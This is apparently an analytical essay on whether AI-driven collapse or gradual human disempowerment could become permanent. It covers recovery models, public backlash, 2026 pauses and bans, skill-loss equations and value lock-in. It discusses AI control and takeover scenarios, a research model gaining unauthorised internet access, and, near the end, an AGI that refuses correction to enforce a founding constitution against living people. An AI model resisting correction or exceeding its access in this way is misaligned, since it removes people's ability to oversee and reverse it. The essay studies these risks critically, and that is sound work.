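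The example shows how a country could collapse, but not why it would stay collapsed. A society can change drastically after passing a threshold and still recover. A worldwide collapse would probably also shut down much of the AI that caused it, because AI needs electricity, chips, and people or machines to maintain its data centres. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the machine economy keeps running and people remain dependent on it.

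### Could the survivors rebuild?

If a disaster killed 99 percent of humanity, about 80 million people would survive, far more than were alive when people built the first cities. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, the population would return to its present size in about 460 years. At 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,600 years, which is still very short compared with how long Earth will remain habitable.

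The survivors would also know much that their ancestors had to discover. Libraries in thousands of towns contain books on medicine, farming and engineering. Even someone who couldn't build a generator would know that generators were possible. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. People have invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it probably doesn't require exceptional luck.

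The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation survived and the population recovered within about two centuries. This also offers some encouragement, though the plague left buildings, tools and fields intact, and most people knew how to grow food.

If machines had run a highly automated society's farms for two generations, few survivors would have practical experience of farming, and the manuals might be on computers that no longer worked. The hospital had the same problem, but here there would be no next town to borrow staff from. But if a few computers and solar panels still worked, an AI that accepted correction could teach survivors almost anything.

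Survivors might have to rebuild in a world that is in worse condition. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to rely more on wood, water and wind. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Climate change, remaining weapons or an engineered disease could do further harm while the survivors were still weak. These problems could delay recovery for a long time, but none could prevent it altogether without affecting every surviving group.

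We can compare these considerations using Greaves's approach. Let r be the chance of recovery, and v the value of a recovered civilisation's prospects as a fraction of today's. If failing to recover is about as bad as extinction, the collapse destroys a fraction 1 − rv of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests thresholds of 50 and 90 percent for counting such a loss as existential. With a 90 percent chance of recovery and prospects 80 percent as good as today's, the collapse destroys 28 percent, which is below both thresholds. With a 50 percent chance and prospects 60 percent as good, it destroys 70 percent, which is existential only at the lower threshold.

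Nobody can measure r or v with any confidence, since no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Still, given the number and variety of likely survivors, recovery is the more reasonable expectation unless something keeps attacking them or the land can no longer feed them. Critch's claim that the Flash War "kills everyone" needs more support than the story provides, because a missile exchange would probably leave survivors far from any target, at least at first.

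Autonomous weapons could be more thorough. Critch also imagines a slow world war in which both sides reluctantly keep building more lethal robots to hunt enemy citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. A slow war gives peacemakers more chances to intervene, and robots that don't resist correction would stop if the right people told them to. But the war might kill everyone with that authority first, and the robots could then carry on with their last orders without resisting anyone. Governments could build weapons that shut down unless somebody regularly renewed the order, but an enemy would then have a strong reason to kill whoever could renew it.

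## Do societies notice and reverse harmful uses of AI in time?

A war between machines might end before anyone could object, but most of the harms described so far would take years. Flattering AI advisers, automated ministries and companies without staff would arrive one at a time, and people could respond with elections, lawsuits and strikes. If no AI resisted correction, those who wanted change would only have to overcome opposition from other people.

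### Time to respond

Davidson thinks this makes a slow loss of influence much less urgent than other dangers from AI. By the time an AI takeover or a coup became obvious, it might be too late to stop, because powerful machines or people would be pushing to complete it, so people have to prepare in advance. If they lost influence gradually, they could watch the early stages, learn how the process worked and respond far better than they could today. They could also ask AI for help, unless it was badly misaligned. Davidson adds that if every human were about to become powerless, everyone would have an enormous incentive to prevent it. He concludes that most of the work on this problem can wait.

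*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* focuses on AI that seeks power for a similar reason. It argues that a system that actively resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable. The paper also describes a passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. It doesn't assess that possibility, so it gives no evidence about how easily people would recover from it.

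### Backlash and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that people would respond. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms include only feedback loops that make things worse, such as companies profiting from automation and spending the money on lobbying for more of it. Societies also have feedback that works the other way, as when companies replace their staff, the staff go on strike, and the government restricts the replacements. In Jedlička's view, both accounts treat people as passive while technology leads to disaster.

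He doesn't claim that either account completely ignores politics. Kulveit and his co-authors mention revolution, but assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent it. Jedlička thinks serious conflict would probably begin much earlier, and describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome.

People act on their interpretation of events, which can be wrong. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, it may demand restrictions on AI. Acting on such beliefs could lead people to address a danger early or to fight the wrong one.

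People harmed by a technology can also mobilise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. But he also expects countermobilisation, in which people whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a wealthy bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend it against the people it has harmed.

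People could also become attached to AI, or come to resent it, in their private lives. In a study Jedlička cites, Nozawa and colleagues found that children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grew up with such companions might campaign on behalf of AI. Others might feel that AI was watching them or telling them how to live. That could provoke what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems to be under threat, and turn them against AI.

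Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has long protected workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. Uneven spread would give some protection against a permanent loss of influence, because a country that kept people in charge could serve as an example or a refuge. The protection would be weaker if that country fell behind and abandoned its rules, as the stricter governments do in the Production Web.

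The remaining mechanism, path dependence, supports the pessimists' view. Early choices can become very hard to reverse even if they weren't the best ones. In 1846, Britain settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks with an Act of Parliament. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory strongly influenced which one became standard. Early decisions about how companies train AI, who may copy it and whose instructions it puts first could last as long.

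Jedlička's central idea is that people may react to vastly more powerful AI before it arrives. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect such AI. A forecast of disaster could then turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing the disaster.

All this makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but conflict doesn't necessarily lead to correction. The Luddites fought hard, but mill owners kept their machines. Jedlička himself says that suppressing an uprising may strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or fixing a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but people who study the past from a surviving civilisation will find many escapes. His paper gives no estimate of how often mobilisation would succeed.

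### How earlier races ended

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give examples of correction that succeeded. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades.

Companies have often competed by neglecting safety, including in American steamboats, meatpacking plants, mines, clothing factories and early aircraft. In each case, companies could leave the cost of accidents to somebody else, and customers couldn't easily tell which company was safe. Once governments made companies bear the cost, through inspections or lawsuits for example, neglecting safety was no longer profitable. Critch's Production Web scenario depends on nobody managing to make companies bear the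 cost of the harm they cause across an entire economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example from AI is self-driving cars, where they think safety records helped determine how companies fared. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry. Its rival Cruise expanded more aggressively and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators have been slow to act. One reason is that researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds have done, whereas when a car hits someone, it is clear which car did it. Another is that people have had more than a century to work out what they expect of car manufacturers, and much less time to do the same for social media companies.

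A gradual loss of influence would be much more like social media than like a car crash. If a city council comes to approve whatever its AI recommends, there is no injured person to bring a lawsuit and no obvious date when the harm occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could concentrate power, weaken democracy and make societies more unequal, and they consider these risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They say little about why such harms would not become permanent, beyond their general view that people will stay in control.

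Much of that view rests on how slowly people adopt new technology. Factory owners took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades.

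In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in a single day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #189*. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly hospitals, courts and factories change how they work. But adoption might not stay slow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that the effects may well be gradual at first but that AI need not keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators might act too late if people adopted AI fast enough. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and don't try to predict what would follow the advanced but still controllable AI they describe.

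### Preparing to recover

Since nobody can foresee every harm, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They suggest early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers, and support for a free press. These measures would help whether or not AI became as powerful as some people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument in a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In the internet's early years, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and programs that copied themselves from computer to computer caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and getting better at repairing them. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Narayanan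 and Kapoor admit that this process was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

The essay is much less optimistic about whether governments will prepare for AI, and calls the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their own defences. A president can restrict an AI company's products with far less help, so restrictions look more attractive even where resilience would work better. Agreeing to act is the third step of correction, and it is difficult even when experts who disagree about AI support the same measures.

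Resilience also works better against sudden harms than slow ones. A bank can recover from a cyberattack by restoring its records, but if citizens have slowly lost their influence over the government, it is less clear what they should restore or when. An automated economy could itself become so resilient that strikes and boycotts would have little effect on it.

### When people lose the means to object

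People might also lose their leverage while they waited. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit again raises the danger that a state might no longer need its citizens' taxes or military service. Citizens could then notice a problem and agree about it, but the government would have little reason to listen.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how timing matters. Suppose the strength of a reform movement is the share of people who want change multiplied by the share of work that humans still do, since that is roughly how much a general strike would hurt. At the start, 10 percent of people want change and humans do all the work. Every year, another 5 percent of the population joins the movement and machines take over another 5 percent of the work. After t years, the movement's strength is

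(0.10 + 0.05t) × (1 − 0.05t)

| Years | People who want change | Work humans still do | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 75% | 26% |
| 9 | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| 14 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 18 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

After 18 years, everybody wants change, but the movement is no stronger than it was at the start. If it needs a strength of 25 percent to win, it can win only between about 4.5 and 13.5 years after the start. If machines took over 10 percent of the work each year instead, its strength would never exceed 18 percent, so it would never win.

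Davidson's case for waiting therefore requires people to learn faster than they lose the power to act on what they learn. This seems likely for many problems. A government that found AI tutors were harming children could replace the tutors at any time, whatever had happened to the job market. Waiting is much riskier if people are losing their ability to make the government respond.

Jedlička's idea of acting in anticipation offers a solution. In the faster version of the model, a movement that began with 30 percent of the population would be strong enough to win immediately, because humans would still be doing all the work. The screenwriters used this kind of leverage when they went on strike over AI while the studios still needed them.

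People could use such an opportunity to secure influence that didn't depend on their work. Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Once everyone had an income from capital, the government would no longer have to decide every year whether to support them. A later government could still confiscate the investments, but it would have to take them from nearly every voter.

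The danger is also smaller than the model implies, because strikes are only one source of power. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, and as Davidson argues, humans would still own the machines. In a country with working elections, 80 percent of the population shouldn't need a strike to change the law, and AI that never resisted correction would carry out the new law at once. But such AI would obey a government that cancelled the election just as readily, and there might be no human clerks or police officers left to refuse.

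### Public opposition in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some early evidence of whether people respond. In the autumn, Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade" over AI, in which people discover that others share a view they had kept to themselves, so more and more of them say it openly. The signs he listed included a resignation, a day of testimony in New York City and a critical magazine article. He also described an organised attempt to stop the cascade by attacking the people and groups associated with AI safety. By November, *AI #195*, another of his weekly reports, covered a protest at Anthropic and lawsuits that aimed to make AI companies stop.

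This looks like the beginning of Jedlička's mobilisation and countermobilisation, though Mowshowitz is taking part in the dispute as well as observing it. It suggests that people won't stay silent about what happens, but it doesn't show that they can change it, and the clearest successes of 2026 were much narrower.

### Robotaxis leave the freeway

Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways across the United States in May 2026, after they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that after the cars returned, three of them drove into an active construction closure on one of California's main highways.

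A Waymo driverless car entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has taken effective action. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

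Every step of correction worked here. A car among construction workers is easy to notice, and the regulator wanted to prevent a death. It could act without anyone else's agreement, the company complied, and passengers could still take slower trips on ordinary streets. The regulator acted even though Waymo says its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. So people sometimes restrict a technology even when it may be safer than what it replaced.

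The case also shows how correction can fall short. Waymo had already stopped once, worked on the problem and returned, but six months after the first withdrawal its cars were making the same mistake. The second failure was easy to see only because it happened in public. Hatlestad, who campaigns for public transport, complains that Waymo has kept other information confidential, including where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. Californian regulators receive the data, but residents can't use it to find out how often a stalled car delays a bus or an ambulance.

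Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected much of this. In 2025 they cited Waymo as the example of a careful company, and said that the threat of losing a licence made companies behave responsibly. The events of 2026 suggest that even a careful company needs a regulator that can take away its licence. Those events are weaker evidence about hidden harms, or about an industry that a state depends on too heavily to suspend.

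### AI companies stop themselves

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now does its most advanced training without live internet access. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

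Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for most purposes, but it covers only the fourth step, carrying out the decision. Somebody must first notice the problem and decide to give the order, which could take days. OpenAI could also agree to act relatively easily, because one company controlled the models and no customer relied on them yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company would delay pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This is a small example of the anticipation Jedlička describes, because the company accepted a delay to avoid a harm that hadn't happened.

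The delay may have had little effect on the wider race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, and it doesn't count any benefit from Anthropic making its own system safer. But it agrees with Critch's claim that interfering with one participant barely changes a robust process. A delay shared by all the leading companies could achieve much more, though they would first have to agree on it.

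### Three trillion dollars of promises

Companies also have growing reasons not to stop. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years, and some items unrelated to AI.

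Path dependence usually starts this way. A company that has promised to rent a data centre until the 2050s loses money whenever the building stands idle, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that would empty the building. Builders, electricity suppliers, lenders and towns that depend on the taxes may side with the company. Jedlička expects people like these to become AI-loyalists, which they could do without wanting humans to lose influence.

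However, $3 trillion of commitments doesn't make a bad outcome permanent. The contracts commit companies to paying for buildings and electricity, but a government could still decide what the computers may be used for. It could ban the use of AI to run a ministry and still allow the same data centre to be used for designing medicines. Companies can also break leases and write off bad investments. Their shareholders and perhaps their banks would lose money, but humanity can recover from a financial crisis. The spending mainly makes people less willing to correct AI and less likely to agree on how.

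### Systems that people can't do without

Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped something early, when the losses were manageable. Sending robotaxis on slower roads left no one without food, and no one's salary depended on an unfinished model. The fifth step of correction, living without what was switched off, was therefore easy in all three cases. It would be much harder for a society that relied on AI for its food, wages and policing, and no event in 2026 tested such a society.

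Failures of ordinary software are a slightly closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils* (2026) describes several in November. Microsoft's email service went down worldwide on the 12th, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted all takeoffs in the United States. On the 17th, an internal update disabled Apple's payment service and app store for hours. The failures may be unrelated, but urgent fixes for flaws that new AI models had found could have contributed.

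People respond to a failure like this by putting up with the disruption while engineers try to restore the same system, not by learning to live without email or air traffic control. That is usually sensible, but it means a short outage gives them little practice at replacing a system they no longer want. They may also have fewer people to fall back on with each outage. In May, the aviation agency had lowered its full-staffing target for air traffic controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, citing efficiency and automation.

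## What would make the loss of human control permanent?

Losing human control of the economy or government would be existential only if something prevented every later generation from taking it back. Otherwise, a later generation might regain control, just as a government that has let its air traffic controllers retire can train new ones, even if it takes years.

Some invented numbers illustrate how hard it is for a loss of control to be permanent. Suppose that each decade, people who have lost control have a 10 percent chance of regaining it and a 1 percent chance of dying out. Recovery is ten times as likely as extinction in any decade, so it comes first about 91 percent of the time. If they never die out, the chance that they still lack control after 500 years is only about 0.5 percent.

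Now suppose the chance of recovery starts at 10 percent but shrinks by a fifth each decade, to 8 percent, then 6.4 percent, and so on. Even if humanity never dies out, the chance that it never recovers is

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.064) × … ≈ 0.60

If life without control is worth nothing, this destroys about 60 percent of the expected value of humanity's future. That loss is existential if the threshold is 50 percent, as Greaves suggests it might be, but not if the threshold is 90 percent. If the chance had started at 2 percent and shrunk at the same rate, the loss would be just over 90 percent.

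A permanent loss of control therefore requires either extinction or a chance of recovery that keeps falling quickly. That chance might fall because people forget how to do the work, because they can't survive without the machines, or because the people in power eliminate every way for others to replace them.

### A model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical argument that people who delegate too much to AI could lose their skills almost irreversibly. Their model has two equations:

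dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first equation describes how skill changes. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate. The small constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn again.

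The second equation describes how delegation changes. K is the AI's skill, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other, and δ sets how strongly the average level of delegation, D̄, influences them.

The equations have two stable outcomes as long as K is below 1. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill left. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps to see where a society would end up:

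| AI skill (K) | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Human skill falls most steeply when AI capability, K, is near 0.85. Around that point, a modest improvement in AI can leave people much less capable, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The paper estimates K by comparing AI test scores with those of human experts. Its estimates are 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so AI may already have passed the threshold.

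The exact figure is not very meaningful, however, because it moves between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 as the other settings change. The equations have two stable outcomes, so the result also depends on the simulated people's starting skill, which is about 80 percent of full skill. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They say existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting, but not yet the sudden collapse or the difficulty of recovery.

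### How fast would skill come back?

The difficulty of recovery matters most here, and the paper overstates it. It says that if people had lost all their skill and then stopped using AI completely, they would need about 2,000 units of time to regain half of it, with α at 0.05. In general terms, that is 100/α. But with delegation held at zero, the first equation can be solved exactly, and the time to go from no skill to half is

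[ln(0.51 ÷ 0.5) − ln(0.01)] ÷ (1.01 × α) ≈ 4.6/α

With α at 0.05, recovery takes about 92 units, which is more than 20 times as fast as the 2,000 units stated in the paper. Reaching full skill would take 2,000 units if people kept learning as slowly as they did on the first day, but in the model they learn faster as they go. A separate test in the same paper gives 77.8 units, almost exactly the equation's result for people who start with 1 percent of full skill instead of none.

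The mistake also exaggerates the importance of ε. If ε were ten times smaller, the paper's formula would make recovery take ten times as long, but in the exact solution the recovery time rises only from 4.6/α to 6.9/α. In the model, a society that had kept a few experts and textbooks would not be much worse off than one that had kept ten times as many.

Converting these units into years is harder, because the paper uses three different values of α:

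| Use of the model | Value of α | Time from no skill to half |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 0.05 per step | 92 steps of unstated length |
| Fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries | 0.013, apparently per year | About 350 years |
| Fit to a study of colonoscopy | 1, with time in weeks | Less than five weeks |

The last value is only a convention, because the calculation for colonoscopy leaves out learning. The second value comes from data on how national averages drifted between 2003 and 2022 as more people used the internet. It can't be the speed at which people learn mathematics from nothing, since children do that in about ten years of school. We therefore can't tell from the model whether a society would need months or centuries.

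With the rates of learning and forgetting from the fit to Park and colleagues' own school data, an average country that delegated completely for a decade would lose 4 percent of its skill and need about eight years to regain it. Park and colleagues nevertheless write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

The second equation gives a better reason to worry, because delegation grows whenever the AI is better than people. A society that is relearning therefore has to keep itself from using AI. Suppose it bans an AI with a skill of 0.9, lifts the ban once people have regained half their skill, and then delegates only 1 percent of its tasks at first. With the paper's standard settings, human skill rises to about 0.7, but delegation grows faster, and the society becomes dependent again. If it waits until skill reaches 0.8, people overtake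 the AI before delegation has spread far, and delegation then shrinks. But if the AI is better than any human could be, people never overtake it, and delegation grows again no matter when the ban ends.

AI that accepts correction would comply with such a ban, but people would also have to obey it for as long as it took, even while neighbouring countries used AI freely. Giving up AI permanently may also be unnecessary. In the simulations with K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI nearly doubled their final skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40 percent raised it to 0.53. AI breakdowns also helped, because they forced people to practise. The Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often.

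### What doctors and pupils lost

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors still did some examinations without AI after its introduction because it was switched on only on some days.

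Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points has a wide margin of error, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed.

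The two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had eroded doctors' skills. It notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the Polish result.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of examinations before AI, 31.5 percent with it and 30.0 percent afterwards. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Neither they nor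 the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after the researchers removed it than before they had it.

The trials used different AI systems and counted different growths, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the Norwegian design is more relevant to permanence because it measured what doctors could do after the AI was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Even if AI makes doctors less attentive, they may recover quickly when they have to work without it again.

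The Norwegian results also weaken the model. Park and colleagues used the Polish result to estimate that doctors lose about 2 percent of their remaining skill each week. At that rate, a doctor who relied on AI would have only about 35 percent left after a year. The Norwegian doctors showed no loss on this scale, although they used AI for only some months.

Some people may never learn a skill, which is a different problem from experts forgetting one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

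When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had never had AI. They had used it as a "crutch" during practice. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. An AI that lets people change it can therefore help prevent the harm, if schools ask for the version that gives hints and pupils put up with it.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens when a whole profession stops training people. People can relearn a forgotten skill as long as someone still has it, good records survive, or an AI is willing to teach it. Skill loss alone therefore seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it.

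### The cost of switching off

Relearning also takes time. Once AI runs the farms, power stations and pharmaceutical factories, switching it off would leave people short of food, electricity and medicine until they could produce enough themselves. If they could at first produce only a fifth of what they need to survive, a sudden shutdown would kill most of them.

An AI that doesn't resist correction doesn't have to stop suddenly, though. It would keep producing food and electricity while people trained to take over. If the share of its needs that the country could meet by hand rose by 5 percentage points each year, the country would be ready after 16 years, and nobody would have to go hungry.

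The difficulty is keeping this up for 16 years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a government cancels the programme to save money, the programme has about a 19 percent chance of being completed. Later governments could try again, but they might have to start from a lower level if the people trained the first time had retired.

Dependence can also grow without any improvement in the AI. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, model an organisation that gives each task to whoever scores highest on

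quality ÷ cost + η × fit

where fit measures how well the rest of the organisation works with that person or system, and η is how much this matters. Every task an AI does improves its fit, because people redesign forms, buildings and training courses around it. Suppose AI starts with a score of 10 and human workers with 8. If better fit adds 6 points to the AI's score over the years, the workers would have to double theirs to win the work back.

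Shu and Wei propose to keep humans in charge by giving AI no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons and power supplies, and no ability to expand its own powers without outside approval. They prove that humans keep the most authority under these conditions, but the conditions already assume most of that conclusion. They also explain that competition gives organisations a reason to relax such limits, since human review is slow and expensive.

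Still, depending on a technology is different from losing control of it. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, and nobody could ban it tomorrow without causing a famine, but governments can decide how much farmers may use and where. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Dependence mainly threatens the other ways of doing the work. As in the Production Web, people who can't switch an AI off may still be able to order it to work differently.

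People could lose the ability to regain control in two ways. If nobody understands the system well enough to say what should change, they can only give vague orders and hope that the AI interprets them well. And if the AI that produces their food answers to a few people, everyone else depends on those few. A ruler could then defeat a protest by closing the shops in one city.

### Fixing the future in place

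Past rulers tried to hold on to power, but all of them eventually lost it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They call a feature of the future locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain.

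The argument has three parts. The first is that AGI could preserve values without losing any detail. Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought, but an AI could store a whole mind that people could question about new situations. Computers can also correct errors by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong about something, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five.

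Second, AGI could carry out those values faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but an institution could staff itself with AI systems that shared its goals. It could test them in simulated crises, have them check each other, and regularly reset them to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start up an untouched copy of the original AI and consult it.

Third, such an institution could survive its enemies and natural disasters if it began with uncontested military and economic power. It could spread copies of everything it needed across the world, and it would have enough loyal AI systems to watch every possible rebel.

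Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of the second part than of the others, because an AI that keeps learning might slowly change its values. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Some lock-in could be good, for example if it permanently protected human rights or democratic elections.

Past regimes have ended through invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders, and removing only one of these causes would not make a regime last much longer. If a dictator has a 3 percent chance each year of falling to a coup, 2 percent of losing a war and 1 percent of dying naturally, the dictatorship lasts about 17 years on average. A cure for ageing would extend this to 20. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which the essay cites, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If obedient AI soldiers also prevented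 coups and no foreign rivals were left, the average could rise to 10,000 years, even with a 0.01 percent chance each year of some other disaster ending the regime.

A regime doesn't have to make its control permanent all at once. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. If each period carried a 10 percent risk of losing power, the government would have nearly an even chance of lasting through seven of them, or 1,270 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If it also cut the risk by a fifth from each period to the next, it would have about a 60 percent chance of never falling. The chance of recovery shrinks over time, as in the earlier calculation, but here the government is reducing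 it deliberately.

### Refusal or obedience?

The most durable arrangement that MacAskill describes violates the premise that AI never resists correction. A dominant power writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and puts that AGI in charge of the army and police. The original AGI is reloaded to check later AI systems and stop them from drifting, as if Americans could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant. If a later generation voted to abolish the constitution, the AGI would stop them. It would then be resisting everyone alive, though arguably still obeying its dead founders.

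A non-resisting AI could enforce the same constitution only for as long as the people with authority over it wanted. Whether the constitution lasted would then depend on those people and their successors, and MacAskill's other mechanisms explain why they might never change their minds:

| What makes power or values last | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| An AGI enforces a constitution that nobody may change | Refuse correction |
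| Rulers stop ageing | Develop the medicine and obey the rulers |
| Rulers replace officials with digital copies of themselves | Refuse correction by anyone else, if the copies count as AI |
| People choose the values of the next generation | Carry out the design |
| People make their own beliefs unshakeable | Carry out the change |
| One group holds all the power in the world | Obey that group |
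| Defence becomes much easier than attack | Obey each defender |
| No important inventions remain that could upset the existing order | Help to make the discoveries |

Most of these require only AI that obeys whoever holds power. MacAskill stresses that lock-in includes cases where the powerful could change society but never choose to. A dictator would have little reason to listen to critics. Rulers who had designed their citizens to be loyal would not need to watch them, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime.

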